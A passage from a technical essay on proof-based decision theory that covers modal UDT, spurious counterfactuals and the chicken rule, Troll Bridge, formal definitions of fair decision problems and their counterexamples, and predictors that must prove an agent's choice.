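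An agent that uses PA+n and checks action 2 first does not reach action 1 until world n + 1. PA+n does not exclude that world, so adding axioms never helps. Part of the failure therefore comes from the search order, which Dai's prose omits. The rest comes from evaluating an action in worlds where the agent takes it for an absurd reason.

### Judging the agent from outside

Fallenstein distinguished first-person and third-person uses of counterfactuals. An agent uses the first kind to ask what would happen if it took an action it is considering. Someone else uses the second kind to ask whether the agent should have acted differently. A theorem stating that an agent chooses optimally needs the third-person kind.

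Fallenstein defined a third-person version based on modal UDT. An action leads to an outcome if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that if the agent takes the action, the outcome occurs.
- PA does not prove that the agent does not take the action.

The second condition excludes implications that are provable only because their premise is refutable. For example, if a program has three actions and simply returns the third, the definition gives no answer about the other two. Fallenstein considered this an advantage because a missing answer is better than a wrong one.

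A problem is "fully informative" for an agent if every action leads to some outcome in this sense. Modal UDT always chooses optimally, by this standard, in fully informative problems. It works down from the best outcome, so the first proof it finds concerns the best outcome that any action leads to. This guarantee does not apply to problems that are not fully informative. For example, suppose the universe rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it is not. PA then proves no outcome for one of modal UDT's two actions, so the problem is not fully informative.

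Fallenstein's version of the five-and-ten problem passes the test. PA proves that action 2 leads to $5 and that action 1 leads to $0, and it doesn't refute either action. The problem is therefore fully informative, and an agent that takes the $5 counts as optimal under the theorem. The test misses the agent's mistake because it relies on the same worlds that led to it. An observer who used PA+1 to judge the PA-based agent that checks action 1 first would at least notice a gap, because PA+1 proves that this agent doesn't take action 1, but would still not learn that action 1 pays $10.

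### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a similar problem as a story and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which in the basic version means that PA is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, wading through the stream instead is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10. Eisenstat's original, *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, has the same structure without the troll.

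The agent chooses the action with the highest provable utility, and checks first whether PA proves that crossing leads to 10. This argument shows that it does not cross:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. From the code, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing leads to 10 or to 0.
3. PA then proves two different utilities for crossing, so it proves that the agent does not cross.
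4. From this, PA also proves that crossing leads to 10, since a false premise implies anything. PA can verify that it has proved this, and the code says that the agent then crosses. So PA proves that the agent crosses.
5. PA has proved both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
6. So if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10.

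A reader found a gap in Demski's version, which applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. The order of the assumptions above avoids this gap. The chain of worlds gives the same result, since the agent crosses only at world 0, where PA is inconsistent.

The agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up looks crazy to Demski. The agent reasons as though crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent. He does not object to the refusal itself, because the safety of the bridge depends on whether PA is consistent, and an agent that needs proof can't establish that.

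The reader who found the gap had earlier objected that the argument depends on details of the agent's code, such as what it does when it finds no useful proof. The search order matters too. By the world calculation, an agent that checks the stream before the bridge takes the stream at world 0, crosses safely at every higher world, and gets 10. Demski replied that a designer would need a way to know the right details in advance, and that the troll can adapt to the agent, for example by also blowing up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default.

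### Is it a mistake not to cross?

One reader found the agent's reasoning quite sensible. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved that it is consistent. Only an inconsistent reasoner can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up, and the agent had better not cross.

Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees that putting the queen in danger forces checkmate in four moves. But the player reasons that only poor players endanger their queen, that a poor player would bungle the next moves, and that the sacrifice would therefore fail. Demski considers this circular because the player's only objection to the move is what making it would reveal about the player.

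The reader replied that the inference can be sound for someone whose skill varies from day to day. Demski conceded this but still held that the inference makes no sense if the predicted blunders are the only reason to think the move is bad. He was less sure that the proof-based agent makes this error, and said he could see himself considering its reasoning sane.

Someone else proposed that the agent's counterfactuals are right for an observer but wrong for the agent. An observer who knows the code and sees the agent start to cross should conclude that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The agent, while deciding, should consider only what crossing would cause. Eisenstat himself similarly objects that the proof reasons backward from the action to its cause. In a causal model, one would cut the links between an action and its causes before asking what follows from the action. He notes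 that nobody had a good equivalent of this operation for logic.

Demski thinks the mistake is clearer when the agent uses probabilities. This agent gives probability 0 to everything PA refutes. If its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses, which is a version of the chicken rule. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

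Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and suppose the agent crosses. Its expected utility for crossing was then −10, lower than for the stream, so it can only have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the bridge blows up. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and the agent stays off the bridge. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion reduced its utility by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing still gained it 10. It is certain of the bad outcome rather than weighing it as a risk, however unlikely it thinks an inconsistency in its logic is.

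Experience of crossing safely might not help either. Demski describes an agent based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that improves over time. The agent sometimes explores at random, and the troll punishes exploration. According to Demski, the agent may cross safely for a long time, then discover the Löbian proof and never cross again. He leaves out the proof for this case, and another commenter doubted that the argument holds there.

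Demski compares this to the smoking lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. A lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. An evidential reasoner may still refuse to smoke because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. He thinks proof-based agents resemble evidential ones because they evaluate an action by adding it to what they know and seeing what follows. Dai's phrase "logical consequences" leaves unclear whether the consequences of crossing include facts about why the agent would cross, but under material implication they do.

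### Keeping counterfactuals apart from proofs

Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) proposes blocking the argument by no longer computing counterfactual expectations from conditional ones. Demski wants the agent to accept every proof it sees and still cross. Suppose that, in Troll Bridge, PA proves that crossing leads to −10. The agent may still expect 10 from crossing when it considers the counterfactual, so it may cross for that reason and get 10. The step from "provable" to "true" then fails, and Löb's theorem no longer applies. That proof therefore does not exist, and the agent never has to act against it.

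Demski also argues that an agent with this freedom can be led into a set of bets that guarantees a loss if its counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. The two must therefore agree in situations that really arise and can differ only in hypothetical ones. He suggests that the agent learn its counterfactuals from what happens when it acts, with constraints that make them converge on its conditional expectations. He had not yet constructed a theory that does this.

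A commenter on *Troll Bridge* worried that an agent of this kind would have to ignore conclusive evidence. Demski replied that any solution must do something like this, because an agent whose expectations always follow logical implication will fail. This is a reason to define "would" by something other than provable implication, but it leaves open what that should be.

### Other objections, and a version without an oracle

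Benson-Tilsen showed that, for his class of agents, playing chicken is the only search strategy that guarantees the best payoff, but he did not find the rule satisfying. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether it would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is also hard to carry over to probabilities, where the problem of spurious proofs becomes one of conditioning on an event with probability 0. An agent could immediately take any action to which it assigns probability 0, but in one framework this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

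Another critic imagined an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it. The agent might prove from brain scans that it will picture a 5 without first proving that it will take the $5. Supposing that it takes the $10 would then imply that it pictures both numbers, and any payoff follows from that contradiction. The critic concluded that the chicken rule does not help, because the agent has proved something only about a correlate of its choice. This objection fails against the 2011 agent. If the scans contradict the supposition, the theory proves that the agent does not take the $10, and the oracle reports this however it is proved. The critic also complained more broadly that the rule prevents one kind of contradiction without defining how to construct a counterfactual, and this is harder to answer.

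In 2023 a LessWrong contributor rediscovered the rule while looking for a version of functional decision theory, a relative of UDT in which an agent chooses the output of the mathematical function it computes. The contributor's agent needs no oracle. For each action a, it goes through proofs in order of length. If it finds a proof that it does not take a, it takes a immediately. If it finds a proof that a leads to some utility, it records the utility, finishes checking the proofs of that length, and then moves on to the next action.

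Suppose the shortest proof that a leads to any particular utility has length n. Then PA has no proof of length n or less that the agent does not take a. If it had one, the agent would find it and take a. PA could verify this because the agent's run up to that point is finite, so PA would be inconsistent. An implication proved by first refuting a therefore can't come before the genuine one. This argument requires only that PA is consistent.

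The guarantee does not cover every spurious proof. A false implication might have a short proof that does not first refute the action, and the agent would then record it and stop. Combining it with the genuine implication would refute the action, but only in a longer proof. The contributor suggested continuing to look for refutations beyond n, for example up to n + 100. This works only if the extended search is long enough to include the combined proof, so the programmer again has to choose a constant.

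Nesov commented that the idea was already known as the chicken rule, and the contributor added a note saying so. The post does not discuss Troll Bridge. According to Demski, that example, which is Eisenstat's, was originally meant to counter definitions of counterfactuals based on proof length, which Demski regards as generalizations of the chicken rule.

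## What counts as a fair problem and an optimal choice

Defenders of UDT and its relatives usually argue that agents who follow these theories end up richer. Nobody expects this in every situation, because someone could always pay people to follow a different theory. Defenders therefore limit the claim to fair problems, which reward an agent for what it does and not for how it reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for example, wrote that functional decision theory appears to beat causal and evidential decision theory in every dilemma where the agent has accurate beliefs and only its conduct in that dilemma affects the result.

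The philosopher William MacAskill quotes this claim in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He finds the argument weak because Yudkowsky and Soares could not define this class of problems or explain why it matters. Provability logic supplies a definition of a fair problem. No theory does best on every problem that fits this definition, but modal UDT does best on any given one if it has the right axioms.

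### A fair problem for every theory to fail

The LessWrong contributor drnickbone gave the first counterexamples in *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012). TDT is timeless decision theory, an earlier theory by Yudkowsky that is closely related to UDT. drnickbone counts a problem as fair if the reward depends only on which boxes the agent takes, and not on how it chooses them or what it chooses in other problems. For example, a problem would be unfair if a box were left empty because the agent runs TDT.

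The first counterexample resembles Newcomb's problem. Before the agent arrives, a truthful being called Omega simulates a TDT agent facing the same situation. Omega puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box, and nothing if it takes both. The other box holds $1,000. A real TDT agent can prove that its choice is linked to the simulated one, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

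This problem meets the definition of a fair problem, because the boxes have the same contents whichever agent is choosing, and all agents who take the same boxes get the same money. Some readers still thought it only seemed fair, since its description names TDT. One of them imagined a copy of TDT that differs only in some irrelevant detail, such as a comment in its code. The copy can tell that Omega did not simulate it, so it can safely take both boxes.

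The example also suggests a way out: give every agent its own comment. In the discussion, drnickbone saw two difficulties. Agents that treat a small difference in code as a reason to choose separately might stop cooperating with near copies of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. Omega could also simulate an agent's exact version, comment included, so every version would still have a problem on which it does worse than the others.

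*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a simpler case. The agent may take only one of two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box is empty if theory X permits taking it and holds $2,000 otherwise.

- If X recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, and anyone who takes the other box gets $2,000.
- If X recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing, and anyone who takes the other box gets $1,000.
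- If X permits both, the opaque box is empty. Always taking the transparent box is then at least as good as anything X permits, and sometimes better.

Whoever fills the boxes needs to know only what X recommends and doesn't have to predict the person who is choosing. X's followers must be able to compute that recommendation anyway.

### Fairness as a formula

Fallenstein made this argument exact in provability logic. Let a and b stand for the actions of two agents, and P(a) and P(b) for the outcomes they get in a decision problem P. The problem is extensional if

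(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

In words, two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. The problem is provably extensional if GL proves this formula. GL proves it whenever the agent's action appears in the problem only outside boxes, because the formula is then a tautology of propositional logic. Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent belongs to this class.

The formula is not trivial, because GL lets us replace a formula with an equivalent one inside a box only when GL proves the equivalence. "0 = 0" and "PA is consistent" are both true, so they are equivalent in fact, but PA proves only the first. A problem that depends on what PA proves can therefore give two agents different outcomes even though they act alike. With the predictor that needs a proof, a program that simply returns "one box" gets the million, while the version of modal UDT that uses PA and tries two-boxing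 first also takes one box but gets nothing.

The informal definition does not settle whether that predictor is fair. The predictor checks only whether PA proves that the agent will take one box, not which decision theory the agent follows. The formal definition requires extensionality, which excludes the problem, so it is narrower than one natural reading of the informal definition.

### Building the evil problem

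Fallenstein calls the problem that defeats a given theory T its "evil" problem. The idea is to compare the agent's action with the action T takes in the same problem, and to pay more if they differ. With two actions and payoffs of $10 and $5, the formulas are:

- $10: ¬(a ↔ b)
- $5: a ↔ b

Here a is the action of whoever is playing and b is the action of T. Any further outcomes never occur. The difficulty is that b has to be what T does in this very problem, which is not yet complete until we know b. The fixed-point theorem solves this in three steps:

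1. Let T play against itself, with b in place of a. It always matches itself, so the outcome is always $5.
2. Look for a b that T would choose in that universe. T mentions outcomes only inside boxes, so there is exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, and we can write it as a closed formula B.
3. Put B into the problem permanently, and leave a open for any agent.

In the finished problem, a appears only outside boxes, so the problem is provably extensional. T gets $5, and an agent that takes the other action gets $10.

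For example, let T be modal UDT with PA, checking action 1 first. The chain of worlds gives its action B:

| World | First "yes" | Action of modal UDT | Action that pays $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 → $10 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | action 2 → $10 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 and up | action 1 → $5 | 1 | 2 |

In reality, modal UDT takes action 1 and gets $5, while a program that simply returns 2 gets $10. Each action pays the same as in the original five-and-ten problem, which modal UDT solves. The two problems differ only in what PA can prove about them. PA proves that action 2 pays $10 in the original problem, but it does not prove this here because action 2 pays $5 at world 1.

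So no modal decision theory does best on every provably extensional problem. By the tests set out earlier, the informal claim hid a real failure, since every exact version of it has the same kind of counterexample. Comparing each theory on the evil problem aimed at it doesn't rescue the claim, because every theory gets the second-best outcome on its own evil problem, so they always tie.

### Longer computations and hidden coins

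Paul Christiano, a coauthor of the paper on FairBot, thought the counterexample relied on a computational trick. To find out which action yields more utility, a causal decision theorist must first work out what UDT does, so it has to think strictly longer than UDT. An agent with more time can be expected to do better. He also thought the counterexample did not refute a weaker standard he had already proposed, that UDT, if told what a competitor chooses, should do at least as well as that competitor on any extensional problem.

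UDT meets this standard in the example where Omega simulates an uninformed agent. Once UDT learns that the causal agent takes both boxes, it can take both too, because Omega simulated only the uninformed version. The reply applies less well when the rival is a program that just returns 2. That program computes nothing, although its author may have done the calculation in advance.

But Christiano soon found a case where the weaker standard fails too. In it, the chance that the opaque box holds the million equals the chance that a UDT agent takes one box *after* hearing that the causal agent takes both. The informed UDT agent's choice now determines whether the box is full, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000, while the causal agent still gets $1,001,000.

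Christiano also suggested that the agent could choose at random in a way the universe cannot observe. Suppose the universe runs its own copy of the agent and rewards any player who picks a different action from the copy. If the agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, the copy does the same independently. The agent then has the same 50% chance of the reward as any other player.

Fallenstein replied that drnickbone had already dealt with this. In the second problem of the 2012 post, the agent may take only one of ten boxes. Omega uses repeated simulations to calculate how likely a TDT agent is to take each box, so it does not need to see the agent's coin. It puts $1,000,000 in the least likely box, or the lowest-numbered of these if there is a tie. The least likely of ten boxes has a probability of at most 10%, so the TDT agent wins at most 10% of the time. Its best response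 is to take every box equally often. The money is then in box 1, and an agent of another kind can work this out and win every time. Omega can make the TDT agent's chance of winning as small as it likes by adding more boxes.

### For every problem, some true axiom

For every provably extensional problem, there is a true formula φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom, gets the best outcome any agent can get on that problem. Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran first proved this more favorable result for agents with a limit on proof length, and Fallenstein then proved it for modal UDT.

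In GL, "PA with φ proves S" becomes □(φ → S), so the agent is still a modal decision theory. The proof goes like this:

1. In an extensional problem, every action has one actual payoff, whoever takes it. Let φ be the complete table of actions and payoffs. It is true by definition.
2. Let u be the best payoff in the table, and a the first action that yields it. If the agent takes a, it acts like a program that simply returns a. By extensionality it gets the same payoff, which is u according to φ. So PA with φ proves "A() = a → U() = u".
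3. The agent's search therefore stops at this proof at the latest.
4. Suppose it stops earlier, at a proof that some action a′ leads to u′. The agent then takes a′, which makes the premise true. PA with φ is sound, so the agent really gets u′.
5. The agent checks better payoffs first, so u′ is at least as good as u. Nothing is better than u, so the agent gets the best payoff.

Step 4 deals with spurious proofs in the same way as the argument about Slepnev's 2010 agent.

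The theorem is consistent with the counterexample because for each problem some axiom works, but no single axiom works for every problem. Adding an axiom creates a different agent, which has its own evil problem.

Such a theorem is useful even though the axiom already specifies the payoff of every action, because an agent can know all the payoffs and still choose badly. In the original five-and-ten problem, PA proves every payoff from a few lines of code, yet Demski and Garrabrant's agent takes the $5. The theorem shows that modal UDT does not have this weakness on provably extensional problems. If it does badly on one, that is because its theory does not prove enough about the payoffs.

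### From the answer to a consistency axiom

Christiano suggested a stronger version, which Fallenstein proves in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*. For any modal decision theory T and any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as T if it uses a sound theory that proves which action T takes on that problem and which outcome T gets.

The argument is almost the same, but it needs only one line of the table. Suppose T takes action a and gets u. By extensionality, the agent's theory proves that modal UDT would also get u by taking a. The search therefore stops there or earlier, and if it stops earlier, the outcome is at least as good.

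It comes close to Christiano's weaker standard, in which someone tells UDT what its competitor chooses. It avoids his own counterexample because the problem stays fixed while the agent's theory changes. In the counterexample, the box depends on what the informed agent does, so giving the agent more information also changes the problem.

The special axioms turned out to be unnecessary. A comment under the same post credits Fallenstein and Herreshoff with noticing that an axiom about consistency is enough. This is because the truth value of every closed formula stops changing at some world in the chain, and PA+n excludes all the worlds below n. If n is large enough, PA+n therefore proves the formula if it is true and refutes it if it is false. The same applies to the table of payoffs, so for every provably extensional problem there is some n such that modal UDT does best with PA+n or any stronger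 theory in the series. The logician George Boolos had already proved the fact about closed formulas. According to the comments, Fallenstein also checked that the result holds for the version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

This resolves much of the worry about handing over the answer. The axioms of PA+n do not mention the problem, and someone who trusts PA already has reason to accept them. A designer who can see the problem's formulas can also find a sufficient n by counting boxes, because a formula with k boxes has its final value by world k.

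But somebody still has to choose n, and no value is large enough for every problem. The table below gives the payoffs on three evil problems when the agent and the target are both versions of modal UDT that check action 1 first. The figures come from a hand calculation using the chain of worlds.

| Agent's theory | Problem aimed at PA | Problem aimed at PA+1 | Problem aimed at PA+2 |
|---|---|---|---|
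| PA | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| PA+1 | $10 | $5 | $5 |
| PA+2 | $10 | $10 | $5 |
| PA+3 | $10 | $10 | $10 |

In this series an agent gets the $10 exactly when its theory is stronger than the target's. The PA+1 agent does slightly better than the theorem guarantees. It cannot prove that action 2 pays $10 for every agent, because action 2 pays $5 at world 1. But the PA+1 agent happens to take action 1 at that world, so it can prove that it gets $10 whenever it takes action 2.

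Here again the strength of the theory, which Dai's prose does not mention, determines whether a sound agent loses $5.

### True fairness and provable fairness

The optimality theorem applies only to problems that are provably fair, and some fair problems are not. In the five-and-ten problem that punishes the chicken rule, action 1 pays $10 unless PA proves that the agent does not take it. The problem is fair, since every agent that takes action 1 in fact gets $10 and every agent that takes action 2 gets $5. But because it is not provably fair, the theorem does not apply, and no axiom of the PA+n kind helps an agent that checks action 2 first.

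Fallenstein suspected that the problem was not provably extensional but had not tried to prove this. The chain of worlds confirms the suspicion. Suppose one program always takes action 1, while an agent takes action 2 at world 0 and action 1 at every higher world. At world 1 both take action 1, but the program gets $10 and the agent gets $0. The agent gets nothing because it did not take action 1 at any lower world, so at world 1 PA "proves" that it never does. Since the same action leads to different payoffs, GL does not prove that the problem is extensional.

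Moving to PA+n does not fix this, because for any n one can choose an agent that first takes action 1 at world n. The theorem still gives no guarantee for this problem. The informal word "fair" covered both true and provable fairness, but the formal optimality result requires provable fairness.

### Another agent, or the same agent acting otherwise

All of these theorems compare what modal UDT gets with what a different program would have got in its place. One can also ask whether the same agent would have got more by taking a different action. Fallenstein calls the first comparison physical and the second logical in *Third-person counterfactuals*.

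The group had discussed both the physical and the logical comparison on the first morning of a two-day visit by Easwaran. They chose the physical one because it looked easier to analyze, not because they thought it was better. They were surprised by how quickly they proved the first version of the optimality result. Fallenstein still thought that the logical comparison "seems to be what we really care about".

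On an evil problem, modal UDT fails by the first comparison but chooses optimally by the second. If we replace modal UDT with a program that returns 2, the payoff rises from $5 to $10. But if modal UDT itself had returned 2, the payoff would still have been $5, because the formula B describes what modal UDT does in this problem and would have been different as well. The previous section's provability test for what an action leads to gives the same result. PA proves that either action leads to $5 for modal UDT, and it refutes neither action.

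An agent can also win by the first standard and fail by the second. One example is a variant from drnickbone's follow-up post, which a participant retold under *Problematic Problems for TDT*. Omega tosses a coin and simulates a causal agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box. The other box holds $1,000.

| | Average payoff | Average payoff if the same theory chose otherwise |
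|---|---|---|
| TDT, which takes one box | $500,000 | $1,000 |
| Causal decision theory, which takes both | $501,000 | $1,000,000 |

The causal agent ends up $1,000 ahead of TDT, but only because TDT's choice fills the box half the time. If causal decision theory recommended taking one box, its followers would get almost twice as much. The participant who retold the variant said that in such problems, the best *I* can do is not necessarily the best *anyone* can do. Another replied that the causal agent makes a stupid mistake and loses less money from it than TDT does.

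Skalse considers a similar defense of theory X, which recommends the transparent box. Its followers get $1,000 and would get nothing if it recommended the opaque box, so X seems to give the right advice. Followers of another theory, Y, do better by taking the opaque box, and they are not making a mistake either. The right choice would therefore have to depend on which theory a person follows.

Skalse suspects that this amounts to saying the two groups face different problems. Their surroundings and observations are the same, but if they know which theory they follow, they assign different probabilities to the contents of the box given each action. Comparing only agents with the same beliefs would remove the counterexample. It would also rule out many comparisons on Newcomb's problem, because a causal and an evidential decision theorist who can predict their own choices also expect different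 contents in the opaque box.

Dai's instruction to choose the best output concerns the second standard, because an agent following it compares what follows from its own possible outputs. The claim that UDT beats its rivals on fair problems concerns the first standard. The evil problem is a counterexample to that claim, but it does not show that an agent following Dai's instruction chose the wrong output.

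MacAskill finds a similar ambiguity in the claim that functional decision theory "gets the most utility". Among other things, the claim can mean that agents who follow the theory do best, that they get the best average results when they face a dilemma repeatedly, or that the theory maximizes expected utility, which rival theories calculate differently. Asking which agents do best is a way to evaluate decision procedures. MacAskill objects that causal and evidential decision theory were meant to evaluate acts, and that the best procedure depends on what the world is like. For example, if people burned followers of functional decision theory at the stake, it would be better to follow a different theory.

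Demski replied in the discussion that UDT has its own clear standard, the highest expected utility according to the agent's prior. He considers UDT optimal by this standard in games with only one player and chance, but says this does not cover games with several players or uncertainty about logic. The evil problems depend on what an agent can prove about its own choice, so they fall outside the cases where his standard is clear.

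The second standard also has a weakness, because it depends on a definition of what would have happened. As the previous section showed, under the formal version of this standard the PA-based agent is optimal when it takes the $5 in the problem that punishes the chicken rule. The first standard detects the mistake, because a program that returns 1 gets $10 in that problem.

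## Being predicted is not the same as being run

In informal accounts of Newcomb's problem, the predictor simply knows what the agent will do. In the formal versions, the outcome depends on how the predictor knows. Modal UDT gets the million from a predictor that runs it, but never from one that needs a proof of what it will do. The optimality theorems generally do not cover predictors that need a proof, which are satisfied only if the agent takes the right action and PA can prove that it does.

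### Two universes that no modal theory can both win

Patrick LaVictoire, working with Marcello Herreshoff, showed how much this extra condition rules out. An agent has two actions, a and b, and faces one of two universes:

- Universe 1 is good if PA proves that the agent does a, and bad otherwise.
- Universe 2 is good if PA proves that the agent does b, and bad otherwise.

Each universe is easy on its own. A program that simply returns a wins in Universe 1, and one that returns b wins in Universe 2. But no modal decision theory wins in both:

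1. A modal decision theory mentions outcomes only inside boxes. At world 0 every boxed formula is true in either universe, so the agent does the same thing there in both.
2. Suppose it does a at world 0. Then "PA proves that the agent does b" is false at every higher world, so Universe 2 is bad in reality.
3. If it does b at world 0 instead, Universe 1 is bad for the same reason.

Nothing the agent does at higher worlds can make up for this. For example, here is modal UDT in Universe 2, using PA and trying a first:

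| World | First "yes" | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a → good | a | good |
| 1 | a → good | a | bad |
| 2 | b → good | b | bad |
| 3 and up | b → bad | b | bad |

In Universe 1 the same agent does a at every world and wins. So in reality it does a in Universe 1 and b in Universe 2, the actions the two predictors try to prove. It still loses in Universe 2, because PA cannot rule out the two lowest worlds, where the agent does a.

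LaVictoire disliked the name "modal UDT" for this reason. He wrote that the agent fails to do "what our philosophical intuitions about updateless decision theory ought to do". But part of the failure comes from the definition of a modal theory. An ordinary program could read the universe's code, return a if it is the code of Universe 1, and return b otherwise. PA can prove what this program does in each case, so the program wins in both universes. A modal theory cannot do this, because its choice can depend on the universe only through what is provable about the outcomes. Dai's agent has no such restriction, since the programmer gives it the world programs themselves.

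A comment under *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* claims that the conflict disappears if both predictors use PA+100, because an agent can do one thing if its proof search succeeds and the other if it fails. The chain of worlds shows that this does not help a modal theory. PA+100 excludes worlds 0 to 99, so up to world 100 both predictors "find" their proofs and both universes are good. The agent therefore cannot tell the universes apart, and it acts the same way in both up to and including world 100. PA+100 does not exclude world 100, so one predictor fails from world 101 on. The same argument works for every PA+n. It also refutes the comment's more general conjecture that one theory can win all N such problems with N actions if the predictors use at least PA+(N−1).

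### A hundred extra axioms

LaVictoire conjectured that a strong enough predictor would correctly predict the escalating version of modal UDT, which uses PA for its first search, PA+1 for its second, and so on. The conjecture assumes that the predictor uses PA+m, where m is larger than the number of searches, and that the payoff is a simple function of the action and the prediction. Under these conditions, PA+m would prove which action the agent takes, and the agent would take the action that is best given a correct prediction.

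*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* refutes both parts. The universe that refutes the claim about prediction is:

```
def U():
    if A() == "a":
        if PA+100 proves "A() = b":
            return 10
        else:
            return 0
    else:
        return 5
```

The agent checks whether a leads to 10, whether b leads to 10, whether a leads to 5, and whether b leads to 5. Only the fourth search succeeds, so it does b and gets 5. PA+100 has 97 more consistency axioms than the theory used in that search, and yet it does not prove that the agent does b. The chain of worlds shows why:

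| World | Action | Does PA+100 "prove" b? | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | a | yes | 10 |
| 101 | a | no | 0 |
| 102 and up | b | no | 5 |

Up to world 100, PA+100 "proves" everything about the agent, so a yields 10 and the agent's first search succeeds. At world 101 the agent still does a, because a has yielded 10 at every lower world. To prove that the agent does b, a theory has to exclude world 101, and PA+102 is the first in the series that does. But if the predictor uses PA+102, the universe changes, and the agent doesn't switch to b until world 104. Whatever theory the predictor uses is therefore two axioms too weak to prove that the agent does b.

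For the other part of the conjecture, we exchange the 10 and the 0 in the program, so that a pays 10 unless PA+100 proves that the agent does b. A program that always does a gets 10. The escalating agent would also do a if PA proved that a leads to 10, but PA cannot rule out that PA+100 is inconsistent and proves everything. The agent therefore does b and gets 5. By the world calculation, it does b at every world from 3 up, so this time PA+100 predicts it correctly, but the agent still gets $5 less than the constant program.

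The post suggests a predictor that could always predict modal UDT. It would use PA plus every true statement of the form "no number has property P", where a calculation can check whether any given number has P. "This proof search never succeeds" has that form, so the predictor would have every consistency axiom it could need. But no program can list all these axioms, so such a predictor is even less like a real machine than one with an oracle for PA.

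### When the agent can simulate the predictor

In these examples the predictor has at least as much logical strength as the agent. Slepnev's post on "agent simulates predictor" describes the opposite case, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists his post and several later ones, including one on whether the problem is fair.

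One way to make it exact is to let the predictor search for a proof, at most N characters long, that the agent takes one box. The predictor fills the opaque box if it finds one. The agent is Slepnev's 2010 agent, with a limit so large that it can work through the predictor's entire search. It reasons like this:

- If the search succeeds, the box is full. One box pays $1,000,000 and two pay $1,001,000.
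- If the search fails, the box is empty. One box pays nothing and two pay $1,000.

The agent can prove which case holds. Either way, it finds that taking both boxes pays more, so it takes both. PA is sound, so the predictor has no proof that the agent takes one box, and the agent gets $1,000.

A weaker agent can do better. If its limit is small enough that a full record of its run fits into N characters, the predictor can find a proof of whatever the agent does. If the limit is also large enough for the agent to work through this general argument, the agent can prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. Only a proof that taking two boxes leads to $1,001,000 could change its choice. If it acted on such a proof, the box would have to be full, so the predictor would have proved, falsely, that the agent takes one box. A sound theory can't prove a false statement, so the agent takes one box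 and gets $1,000,000, which is $999,000 more than the stronger agent gets.

A reader asked what would happen if the strong agent proved that using any proof longer than N leaves it with only $1,000. The reply was that the agent could prove this, but the existing versions of the theory had no way to respond. The agent loses only because it acts on the long proof, and it would succeed if it could find the proof and ignore it. Another reader argued that if simulating the predictor settles the agent's choice, then the real choice came earlier, and the ordinary Newcomb question applies to that choice. This is a reasonable reading of the story, but the 2010 agent has no earlier point at which to choose, because it runs a single search that includes the facts about the predictor.

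### Giving in to a fixed demand

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, which they credit to Slepnev, where prediction hurts an agent in a similar way. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise both get nothing. One player is a human, and the other is a proof-based UDT agent that can simulate the human completely.

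The human doesn't know in detail how UDT works but has heard that it predicts very well. They reason that if they write 9, the UDT agent will foresee this and write 1, so they write 9. The agent does as they expected, and the human gets nine times as much despite being the worse predictor. Soares and Fallenstein call this uncomfortable because it seems unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent.

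The game is easy when written as a universe program, because the human's number is just the constant 9. The agent gets $1 for writing 1 and nothing for any other number. This problem is provably extensional, and 1 is the best answer. The human chose 9 because of what they believed about the agent, but the agent's proofs concern only what follows from its action, and the human writes 9 whatever the agent does.

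One reader objected that a real UDT agent would reason differently. An agent that always wrote 5 would get a reputation for not giving in, so people would be less likely to write 9 against it. The reply was that most people agree with this as philosophy, but proof-based UDT gives in by definition. The hard part, according to the reply, is to write down an algorithm that reasons as the reader described. The reader's argument also assumes that the human would have noticed that the agent refuses such demands. If the human writes 9 regardless, refusing costs the agent its only dollar. Dai's instruction to choose the output with the best consequences doesn't settle which kind of human the agent is facing, or whether the demand counts as a consequence of the agent's output.

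### Cooperation by proof

Proof also allows some predictions that running the other program does not. If two programs in a prisoner's dilemma each run the other's code to see what it will do, neither ever finishes. Several authors independently proposed avoiding this with a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot. It is safe but brittle, since two CliqueBots defect against each other if they encode formulas as numbers in different ways.

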